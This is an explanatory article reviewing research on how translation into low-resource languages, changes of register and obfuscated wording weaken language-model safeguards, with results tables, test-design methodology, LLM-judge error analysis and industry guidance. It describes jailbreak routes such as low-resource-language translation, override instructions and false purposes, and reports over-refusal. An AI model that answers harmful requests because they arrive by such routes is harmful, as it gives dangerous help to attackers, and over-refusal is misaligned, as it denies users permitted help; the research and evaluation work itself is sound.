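# How language, literary register and coded wording change the safety behaviour of language models

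## What does it mean for a safeguard to react to wording instead of meaning?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. This first stage of training, called pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities, including some command of dozens of languages and most writing styles, but does not teach it to refuse requests. Developers therefore add further training, and often filters around the finished model, to prevent it from helping people build weapons or commit fraud. Since 2023, researchers have studied how well these safeguards work when someone makes the same harmful request in another language, in an archaic or literary style, or in code words.

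### Two layers of protection

The first layer sits inside the model. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer tunes the language model towards answers that score well. For harmful requests, those answers are mostly *refusals*: responses in which the model declines a request because it judges it harmful. Testers then try to get round the refusals, a practice called red-teaming, and the developer patches the holes they find. (A safe response need not be a refusal. A model can also answer a question about poisons in general terms and leave out the detail that would help a poisoner.)

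The second layer is a *guard model*, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Large developers tend to use both layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection for the company's newest flagship model. The layers can fail independently. The guard model might miss a request in an unfamiliar language that the main model then refuses, or it might block one that the main model would have answered. An outside tester often cannot tell which layer stopped the request.

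### Surface and semantic coverage

Suppose a shop tells a new assistant never to sell fireworks to children, and teaches him the rule by example. In every example a child asks, "Can I buy some fireworks?", and the right answer is no. He learns this perfectly. Then a boy asks for a box of bangers for Saturday, and the assistant fetches one. A girl asks in Polish, which he speaks, and he fetches her a box too. He understood both children well enough to bring the right box, but didn't see that the rule applied.

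A safeguard that reacts to wording has *surface coverage*, meaning it works for the wordings seen in training and fails for others. A safeguard with *semantic coverage* responds to what someone asks for, however they word it.

A shop assistant who spoke no Polish would also have sold the girl nothing, but only because he didn't understand her, and she would lose that protection once he learned the language. If a test counts only harmful answers, a model that fails to understand a harmful request in this way will look safe. The shop assistant can also make the opposite mistake and turn away an adult who wants a book about fireworks, because he reacts to the forbidden word. When a language model refuses a harmless request, this is called *over-refusal*.

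Safeguards vary in how many wordings they cover, and one that reacts to wording can look the same from outside as one that reacts to meaning for a long time. If a developer adds training examples for each new wording as it is discovered, the safeguard will cover more wordings and the model will pass every old test. Testers can tell the two kinds of safeguard apart only by using wordings that the model has not been trained on, which is why test design matters so much in this field.

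### What a change of wording changes

Translation changes the vocabulary and grammar of a request, and often its script, but anyone who reads the new language can still see the aim. A change of dialect, or of script alone, also leaves the aim intact. Many Arabic speakers, for example, type Arabic in Latin characters, a system called Arabizi. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models responded safely to standard Arabic script but unsafely to Arabizi. It also discusses *code-switching*, the mixing of two or more languages within one message, which is common among bilingual people but mostly missing from safety tests. Translation does not always preserve the harm exactly, though. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western ways, and a literal translation would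 lose the insult.

*Register* is the variety of a language that suits a setting or genre, such as legal prose, slang, verse or an archaic style. Changing a request's register alters its wording, its sentence structure and the kind of document it resembles, but usually keeps the same language and leaves the aim explicit. Writing the request in Latin or classical Chinese changes both language and register, so a safeguard failure there has at least two possible causes.

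In a request with *obfuscated intent*, the user hides the aim behind substituted words, euphemism, indirect reference or a false purpose, though the language and register may stay the same. In the shop, this is the child who says that the box is for her father, who is waiting outside. A good Zulu translation keeps all the meaning of the English request, whereas a euphemism leaves some out, and the reader has to supply it from context. Some of these requests would also fool a careful human, so a lapse on obfuscated intent is weaker evidence of surface coverage than a lapse on a faithful translation.

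### Two explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two failure modes of safety training to explain why a model might understand a harmful request and answer it anyway.

They called one of them *competing objectives*. Training rewards a model for being helpful and following instructions, but also for refusing harmful requests. Some prompts bring these goals into conflict, and the model complies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question.

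The other is *mismatched generalisation*, in which safety training fails to carry over to a domain where the model is still capable. The mismatch arises because pretraining text covers many languages and centuries of styles, while safety training draws on a much narrower set of examples, most of them in English, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Let $C$ be the set of requests that a model can understand and answer, and $S$ the set that its safety training effectively reaches. The model refuses harmful requests that are in both sets, and it cannot give a useful answer to any request outside $C$. The dangerous region is $C \setminus S$, the requests that the model can answer but that its safety training does not reach.

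It follows that harmful answers should be most common in languages and styles that a model handles reasonably well but seldom met in safety training. In still rarer languages, the model should give fewer harmful answers because it gets confused, but it should not refuse more often. The same reasoning suggests that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, since a more capable model has a larger $C$. *Jailbroken* draws that conclusion and argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

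Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation can contribute to the same failure. Translating a request adds no new pull towards helpfulness, so competing objectives alone cannot explain why a model refuses in English and complies in Zulu. But if refusal training is weaker in Zulu, the ordinary pull towards helpfulness has less to overcome. Giving a false purpose for a request seems to work mainly through competing objectives, and using an unusual language or register mainly through mismatched generalisation. Code words could plausibly involve both.

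### The first measurements, in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took the 520 harmful instructions of a standard test set, AdvBench, and used Google Translate to put them into twelve languages. They sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English, and had people label each one as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. The twelve languages included four *low-resource* ones, languages with little digital text and few language-technology tools, whatever their number of speakers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

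| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The pattern is close to what mismatched generalisation predicts. Zulu requests produced the largest number of harmful answers. Hmong requests produced far fewer, but GPT-4 refused fewer than one in twenty of them, so the lower number doesn't show better protection. Most of the rest produced gibberish, an English translation of the request, or a guess at its language. Yong and colleagues also judged some of the on-topic answers less detailed than the harmful answers that a known English-language attack got from the same model.

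The 79% figure usually quoted from this paper counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of the four low-resource languages yielded a harmful answer. That is a fair model of a person who keeps trying, but the average success rate across the four languages is about 35%. The paper claims only to show how GPT-4's safeguards fail and leaves open why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how the model learned these languages.

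Machine translation was an obvious weak point. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, avoided it by having native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, a collection they named MultiJail. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with anything under 0.1% counting as low-resource. The *unsafe-response rate*, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, rose as that share fell:

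| Model | English | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 10.16% |

The paper classes Bengali as low-resource and puts its native speakers at about 285 million. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of the Bengali prompts, very close to the 13.27% in the earlier table. The earlier test used the same version of the model but different requests and a different translation method, so bad machine translation probably did not produce the Bengali result. The two papers disagree about whether Bengali is low- or mid-resource, so the categories are only a rough guide. Deng and colleagues also worried about people with no hostile intent, such as a Bengali speaker who asks about self-harm and gets an answer that an English speaker would not.

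In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues combined each prompt with a ready-made English instruction designed to override safeguards. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate rose from 0.63% to 72.06% in English, and its average in the other nine languages reached 80.92%. The steady rise in unsafe responses from high- to low-resource languages mostly disappeared. They suspect that the hostile instruction largely determines the model's response, so the language makes little difference. In Wei's terms, the strong effect of competing objectives masked that of mismatched generalisation.

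*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presents XSafety, a benchmark with 2,800 test items on 14 safety issues in each of ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the items. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the English items and to an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages. Google's PaLM-2 gave unsafe responses to 10.3% in English and an average of 18.7% in the others, so ChatGPT's lead was much smaller outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute that lead to extra safety work done mostly in English. If they are right, the benefit only partly carried over to other languages.

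XSafety, however, defines "unsafe" broadly. It includes insulting role-play and multiple-choice questions about everyday physical dangers, and those questions were the hardest category outside English. A model that picks the dangerous option in Hindi may just be less capable in Hindi, which would not be a failure to refuse. Another result from the paper fits mismatched generalisation better. Instructing ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language cut its average unsafe rate from 16.8% to 9.7% across four languages and three of the hardest topics. Apparently ChatGPT had some protection that prompts in other languages did not activate, though establishing whether a model detects the harm in such cases requires evidence from inside the model. The effect also varied widely by language, with the unsafe rate falling from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian but only from 23.7% to 20.3%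 in Japanese.

Developers have replaced all of these models several times, so the numbers describe only older models. The explanation is still in use, but it remains a hypothesis. The 2025 taxonomy calls it a prominent one and adds that the specific reasons for such failures are still insufficiently understood.

### How English is the safety work?

Mismatched generalisation assumes that $S$ is small outside English. Outsiders can't check this directly because companies rarely publish their safety-training data, but the research literature provides indirect evidence. For their 2025 review, Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers published at Association for Computational Linguistics venues from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They discarded 28% as irrelevant and recorded which languages the rest studied. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese,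 the second most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Every paper on other languages named them, but 50.6% of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, as if a result in English applied to language models in general.

Rarer languages mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages and so has little room to examine what goes wrong in Afrikaans. The review covers venues where its authors expected more linguistic diversity than elsewhere and leaves out the machine-learning conferences, so the true imbalance may well be larger. The review also examined 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Of these, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Other companies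 may have done this work without reporting it.

In a later review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) examined 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and similarly found that models are typically safer in English than in other languages. They add that guard models such as Llama Guard are also trained mostly on English data. If so, guard models may work least well in the languages where the main model's own refusals are weakest.

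Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that violated the company's policies, based on a shortened round of tests run only in English. A score like that doesn't show whether a safeguard reacts to meaning or to wording. Later testing covered more languages. *Section 8*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. This is progress since 2023, but all seven languages are widely spoken, and none is among the four in which GPT-4 did worst.

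## How can a test isolate the effect of wording?

To isolate the effect of wording, a test should keep everything else about the requests the same. Suppose a tester sends one child into the shop to ask for fireworks in English and another to ask for matches in Polish. If only the second child comes out with a box, the tester can't tell whether the language or the item made the difference. Tests of language models can have the same problem, though the extra differences are harder to spot. One set of requests may be milder, the tester may have given one set more attempts, or the program that grades the answers may be worse at one of the languages.

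Testers usually use a *matched pair*, which is two versions of one request that have the same aim but differ in language, style or wording. The tester chooses harmful requests (called items), makes a second version of each, and adds harmless requests in the same language or style. The tester then sends every request to the model several times, labels the answers and compares the rates. Each step prevents a different error.

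### Choosing the items

If an item isn't harmful, the model is right to answer it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that one of the 160 "harmful" prompts in a large study of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's refusals) asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activity, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The study had reported that models answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set at the first attempt, with the prompts undisguised. In a test that compares two languages, items like these raise the answer rate in both and shrink any difference between them.

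The items also have to mean the same thing in each language. Wang and colleagues drew most of their XSafety benchmark from a Chinese dataset. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), they went through the sentences by hand, removed those tied to Chinese culture and collected 200 items for each safety issue. This makes the languages easier to compare, but it also excludes harms that exist in only one place. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud around *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that Korean tenants pay, which a tester would not find by translating a list of English scams. A tester therefore has to decide whether to study wording or the risks people face in a particular country, because the best items for one are poor items for the other.

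### Making the second version

Machine translation is the cheapest method, but it can introduce many errors. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured these errors while building a benchmark of 45,000 items in twelve languages. When a language model translated the items without further checks, 71% of the sampled Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. They then had a model grade each translation on whether it kept the harmful intent and suited the local culture, had a model rewrite the weak ones, and passed everything to human reviewers. The error rates fell to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay.

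A bad translation can bias the result in either direction. If it turns the request into nonsense, the model will look safe. If it drops the harmful part, the model will answer an innocent question, and a careless grader may count that as a failure. Human translators make mistakes too. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found severe mistranslations even in MultiJail, which native speakers had translated. They treat these as bugs in the dataset.

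Safety-trained models are poorly suited to translating harmful text. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 benchmarks, describes one whose developers found that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers, so they switched to Baidu Translate. If they had kept the softened translations, models might have looked safer in the second language only because the text was milder.

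In adaptation, often called transcreation, the translator also changes names, institutions and idioms to suit the local setting. In native authorship, speakers write items from scratch or collect them from local sources. Both cost more than translation. According to Mustafa and Wu, one project paid professional transcreators between 19 and 54 dollars an hour across 28 languages, and another needed more than 20 institutions to cover 15 African languages. Of the 37 benchmarks, 8 used only native material, 2 used only translations, 2 used only synthetic text, and the other 25 mixed methods.

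The expense makes the language more realistic, which can expose unsafe behaviour that a benchmark in formal prose would miss. Mustafa and Wu cite a study of Indonesian in which models that seemed safe on formal prompts gave unsafe answers far more often to prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

But test items match less closely across languages as their wording becomes more natural. An adapted item that names a local bank may be slightly more or less dangerous than the original. LinguaSafe, by Ning and colleagues, mixes translated, transcreated and native items, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the native ones lack matched counterparts in other languages. GPT-4o's vulnerability score in LinguaSafe, where lower is safer, was 15.60 in English and 30.47 in Hungarian. Some of that gap could come from differences between the items. The score also averages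 the model's ability to recognise harmful content in multiple-choice questions with the safety of its own answers, so it isn't an unsafe-response rate.

Ning and colleagues filtered the native items for harmful content with Llama Guard 3 and another classifier. If those classifiers miss harm expressed in local idiom, the filter may have removed some of the material that makes native data worth collecting. A tester who wanted realistic items that match across languages could translate native items into English, though that would reintroduce translation errors.

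The same trade-off applies to changes of style. Turning a request into verse will probably drop some details and add others, and rewriting it as an archaic letter may add courtesies or a stated purpose. One way to check for such changes is to show a reader only the rewritten version and ask what its author wants.

### Adding harmless counterparts

A model that refused every message in Bengali would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful Bengali requests. Testers catch this by adding *harmless counterparts*, which are innocent requests in the same language or style. If the model answers a request for a bread recipe with gibberish, it is probably too weak in the language for its safety score to mean much. If it writes the recipe but refuses to explain how to kill weeds, it is over-refusing.

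Ning and colleagues include items of the second kind, harmless ones that a model is likely to mistake for dangerous. Their oversensitivity rate averages how often a model wrongly marks these items as harmful and how often it refuses to answer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score was 13.95 in English but only 6.97 in Arabic and 5.93 in Thai, the two languages in which it was also highly oversensitive. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training may have lacked borderline examples in those languages. If so, it appeared safer there partly because it was more likely to treat any item as harmful.

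Most multilingual tests can't detect over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, only 5 measure it systematically and 7 don't measure it at all. Mustafa and Wu also report an extreme case involving filters that block text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. They might have looked excellent in a test that used only harmful requests.

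### Sending each item more than once

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request 90% of the time in both English and Zulu, so the wording has no effect. A tester sends 100 requests once in each language. The model refuses about 90 of them in English, and answers about 9 of those 90 in Zulu. The tester reports that translation bypassed the safeguard in 10% of the cases where the English version failed to, but those answers were due to chance.

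If she had sent the same 90 items in English again, the model would have answered about 9 of them too. If she had also looked at the 10 items it had answered in English, she would have found that it refused about 9 of them in Zulu.

Her 10% is an unsafe-response rate conditioned on a safe English answer:

$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{\text{items safe in English but unsafe in the other version}}{\text{items safe in English}}$$

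This rate is useful because it leaves out items that the model answers whatever the wording, such as the question about dating apps, which can't show an effect of language. But it also selects the items on which the model happened to do well in English, so we should expect some decline on a second sample in any language. And it can't show that a model is safer in the other language, because it ignores every item that went wrong in English. To isolate the effect of language, a test needs to compare the conditional rate in Zulu with the same rate for a second English sample. Here both are 10%, so the estimated effect of language is zero.

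Testing each item more times gives a steadier estimate. Zhang and colleagues sent each item ten times to each of 61 model configurations and collected about 1.9 million responses. They chose ten after running a simulation in which one underlying trait, a model's general safety, drove all the results. With one sample per item, the strongest pattern in the data accounted for only 24% of the variation, because chance obscured the trait's effect. That figure rose to 73% with ten samples and over 85% with thirty. They also found that models answered less consistently in low-resource languages, so a single sample is least reliable in the languages that people most want to test.

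A tester who samples each prompt repeatedly must choose how to combine the answers. The model in the example has an average unsafe-response rate of 10% however many samples she takes. But if she counts an item as unsafe when *any* of ten samples is unsafe, the rate becomes $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The average describes what an ordinary user will see, while the higher figure describes what someone who keeps trying will get. Either measure is legitimate if she uses the same one for each language.

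In the 2023 test that produced the well-known 79% bypass rate for GPT-4, the attacker had four attempts, one in each of four low-resource languages, but only one attempt in English. With four attempts, the imaginary model above would show a "bypass" rate of 34% even if language had no effect. The extra attempts explain little of GPT-4's result, because its English rate was 0.96%, and four independent attempts at that rate would succeed on at most about 4% of items. They might explain a smaller gap between languages.

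### Labelling the answers

Suppose 100 harmful items produce 60 refusals, 25 unsafe answers and 15 garbled replies. The unsafe-response rate is 25/100, or 25%, over all items, and 25/85, or 29.4%, if the tester leaves out the garbled replies. The first rate measures how often an attacker succeeds, and the second estimates how often the model complies when it gives an intelligible reply.

Counting or excluding unclear replies can change which language looks worst. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, Zulu looked much worse than Hmong when unclear replies were counted, but excluding them reverses the order, with rates of about 76% for Zulu and 86% for Hmong. The Hmong figure is weak evidence, though, because it rests on only a third of the requests, and those may have been the easiest for GPT-4 to interpret. It is safest to publish the number of unclear replies and the rates with and without them.

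Choi and colleagues built this distinction into XL-SafetyBench, which has 5,500 test cases across ten country-language pairs. They tested 10 leading models and 27 local models built for particular countries. Their grader sorts each reply to a harmful request into one of five classes. Three count as unsafe: harmful answers specific to the country, generic harmful answers, and partial or indirect help. The fourth is for refusals that engage with the request, and the fifth, "neutral safe", is for irrelevant or incoherent replies. They publish the neutral-safe rate beside the unsafe-response rate, so readers can see whether a low unsafe rate comes from refusals or from irrelevant and incoherent replies.

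For the leading models, a low unsafe-response rate generally does reflect safe behaviour, since their rates of irrelevant ("neutral-safe") answers were close to zero. Among the local models, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to have more irrelevant ones (a correlation of −0.81), which Choi and colleagues call "comprehension-masked safety". CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, had an unsafe-response rate of only 8.0%, but it scored near chance on a general test of language ability.

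Some of that correlation arises, as they acknowledge, because a reply can't be both unsafe and irrelevant. Two other results strengthen the case. Of seven local models with unsafe-response rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. Models that often failed to engage with the benchmark's innocent tasks also tended to give irrelevant replies to harmful requests. The innocent tasks served here as harmless counterparts. Such counterparts are needed even with five labels, because a model that gives a stock refusal whenever it is confused may still appear to be refusing because the request is harmful.

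XL-SafetyBench can't isolate the effect of language because it uses different test items for each country and only one language per country. The average unsafe-response rate was 34.5% for the United States and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates, but the difference could be due to Arabic, the local subject matter or the particular attack prompts. Choi and colleagues suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

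Another part of the benchmark, on local taboos, comes closer to a test of wording. One example is giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. The leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average when a short request centred on the taboo, but 49.9% of the time when the same taboo was a passing detail in a larger task. Every model did worse on the larger tasks. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but often failed to use it.

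### Checking the judge in each language

People can't label millions of replies, so most testers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels responses as safe or unsafe. The judge makes mistakes, and it may make different ones in different languages. Let $\alpha$ be the true unsafe-response rate, $t$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe. On average, the measured rate will be

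$$m = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two models that both give unsafe answers 50% of the time. Their judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet it estimates the unsafe rate at 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This implies that it catches 76% of the first model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The same algebra applies if the two sets of replies come from one model in two languages. A judge that is equally accurate in English and Zulu could therefore show a gap of 14 percentage points between them when the true rates are the same.

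This does happen between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of giving safe answers that judges often mistook for harmful ones. It is easy to imagine a judge making the same mistake with an indirect refusal in another language. If native speakers label a sample in each language, the tester can estimate $t$ and $f$ and correct the measured rate:

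$$\alpha = \frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

The existing checks are useful but limited. Choi and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 replies from each of seven countries, leaving France, Indonesia and Türkiye unchecked, and found 82.9% agreement overall. Zhang and colleagues report 93.2% to 96.6% agreement on whether replies were safe, but their sample of 300 across ten languages has only 30 replies per language, too few to estimate two error rates precisely. Native speakers took part for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while the evaluators relied on Google Translate for other languages.

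### Comparing one test with another

A tester can compare two wordings within one test by using matched items, equal numbers of attempts and a checked judge. Comparing rates from different tests is much harder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show that the new drug is better, because they measure survival over different periods.

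A sound comparison must meet both of two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, and *measurement validity* requires that the published rates measure those quantities accurately. A larger sample can't fix a test that fails either condition, because it reduces random error but not systematic error.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published claim that one jailbreak method beat another by 89% to 31%. The higher-scoring method was judged on the most harmful of 392 answers per request, while the other had only one answer per request. If a request has just a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, 392 attempts will produce at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time. They also sent undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at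 least one answer as harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent success could come from repetition.

Differences between multilingual tests can also be mistaken for differences between models. Zhang and colleagues report unsafe-response rates of 4.2% to 6.6% for the GPT models they tested, whereas Choi and colleagues report 47.1% for GPT-5.4. Differences between the tests could account for all of this roughly tenfold gap, even if OpenAI's models had not become less safe. Choi and colleagues used disguised requests, selected because they had already worked on other models, and counted partial help as unsafe.

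Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming that only looks for failures. One harmful answer in Zulu proves that the model can give harmful answers in Zulu, even if the test has other faults. Their two conditions are sufficient for a sound comparison, so a test that falls a little short of them can still be useful. Small errors in translation or grading could easily produce a difference of five points, but they could hardly explain the gap between English and Zulu in the 2023 test of GPT-4.

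### What developers recommend

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, published guidance on applying these ideas to the most dangerous subjects. The brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. It contains no new measurements.

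Since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of coverage. High-priority languages would get full evaluations, and the Forum would choose them based on numbers of speakers, the presence of hostile groups, and the variety of scripts and language families. A second group would get basic evaluations, and low-resource languages would get a safety floor and targeted research. However, an attacker can pick a language from the bottom tier, as the GPT-4 results showed. The Forum recognises this and recommends broader coverage for jailbreak tests than for ordinary use, but it doesn't specify how broad.

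It also recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because refusals and filters need different fixes. Running the same matched pairs through the model alone and then through the whole product would help locate the fault.

For these subjects, the Forum wants evaluators to measure how much the model helps someone beyond what they could achieve without it. A model might break its developer's policy in Thai yet reveal only what a Thai web search would have found. Few people know both the language and the science needed to judge this. The Forum recommends that native speakers write the adversarial requests. It also recommends that developers validate LLM judges separately for each language, partly because a recent international joint test found large disagreements between LLM judges and human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

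It recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often the human raters disagreed. Averages can hide large differences. In Choi and colleagues' results, Grok 4.20 has an average unsafe-response rate of 30.6%, but its rate is 3.1% on the American items and 48.2% on the Spanish ones. Those items differ, so the gap doesn't prove a language effect, but developers can use it to decide what to investigate.

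The last recommendation, from the Frontier Model Forum, is to keep test sets private and replace old items regularly. A realistic question about a biological weapon can itself contain dangerous information, which could leak through any translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles it. Export-control law may also restrict who can see the question. Test items can also end up in training data, and a model may then do well on them without being safer in general. Translation makes this harder to detect, because a model may have trained on the English original of an item that looks new in Korean.

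Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the items are harmful, the translations are faithful and the rates are comparable. The Forum proposes publishing the methods and overall results, with a datasheet on the threat model, baseline and cultural assumptions, while keeping the sensitive items private. Outsiders could then see how many attempts each language got and how the developer checked its judge. They would still have to trust the quality of the translations, unless a body such as a national AI safety institute could inspect the items under secure conditions.

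## How much does safety behaviour differ between living languages?

Recent papers such as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still quote the 79% bypass rate that Yong, Menghini and Bach obtained from GPT-4 in 2023. Tests from 2025 and 2026 use newer models and many more languages, and nearly all still show weaker safeguards outside English. Their estimates of the gap differ, partly because they count different things.

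### An international joint test

Singapore's AI safety institute led one of these tests (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). It worked with similar institutes and other public bodies from the UK, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the European Union. The group started with 699 prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They used human and machine translation to put these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts, though some languages received only part of the set.

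Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), answered the prompts. The report calls them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. A third model judged the answers, and people in the participating countries also reviewed the answers. Where the human and model labels differed, the human label was used.

The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that are both safe and relevant, so an off-topic answer can hurt a model's score even though it would lower an unsafe-response rate. Model A averaged 85.1% and Model B 73.7%. No language fell below 80% for Model A or 60% for Model B, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Most languages scored slightly below English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of digital text. On privacy, however, English scored below each model's best other language, by about 8% for Model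 A and about 14% for Model B.

Jailbreaking was the weakest category in every language. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, acceptability fell to around 50% for at least one of the models. The jailbreaking prompts are designed to make a model ignore earlier instructions or reveal a password. The testers put the instructions and the attack in a single message, whereas a real product would separate them. This made it unclear which part took priority, so the low scores may exaggerate the weakness. The two models' scores also differed more in Swahili than in other languages, by up to 31 percentage points in one category, so neither model's result is a good guide to safety in Swahili generally.

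The LLM judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Usually the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model listed the practical requirements and recommended a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the recommendation, but the human reviewer thought the detail would help someone carry out the test.

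The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gap between English and the other languages, so an unchecked judge could have hidden that gap or doubled it. Polite refusals may cause further errors, since the models tended to avoid a flat "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem rude.

Canada's reviewers found no gap between Cantonese and English. Items that went wrong only in English were about as common as items that went wrong only in Cantonese. But their test left out the jailbreak prompts and covered only privacy and intellectual property. They also found that some requests weren't harmful in Canada. For example, copying *The Waste Land* doesn't breach copyright there, because T. S. Eliot's rights expired at the start of 2016.

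For most languages, the institutes ran each prompt once and had few reviewers, and Vij and colleagues call the results indicative. But they report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers rather than from reviewers' taste.

### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) covers far more languages, testing ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It appears to be the study that Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data, first announced in November 2025. Both report the same number of models and languages, their titles are nearly the same, and a Welo Data press release (2026) names Migone as the company's vice-president of research and innovation. The announcement and the paper should count as one piece of evidence, from a company with a commercial interest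 in the result.

For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data took prompts from five existing collections, including AdvBench and MultiJail, and translated them with commercial software. People checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader labelled the models' answers. The 210,000 answers work out to about 266 prompts per model in each language. Some of the prompts were controversial or safe rather than harmful.

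Migone's main measure is the conditional rate, which is the failure rate in other languages among items the model answered safely in English. Its average ranged from 21.9% for one model to 44.4% for another, though chance probably accounts for some of these failures.

Welo Data had earlier reported that unsafe-response rates rose by at most 25 percentage points from English to the low-resource languages. This is consistent with a conditional rate of 44.4%, because the difference between the overall rates also subtracts the items that became safe in the other language.

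Welo Data found the worst results in two language families, Niger-Congo (which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu) and Nilo-Saharan (which includes Luo), and the ten models broadly shared this pattern. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in these families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds exaggerate differences in rates. If the Indo-European rate were 30%, for example, the rates in the other two families would be about 41 to 45%. Word order, the only grammatical feature the company tested, made no meaningful difference.

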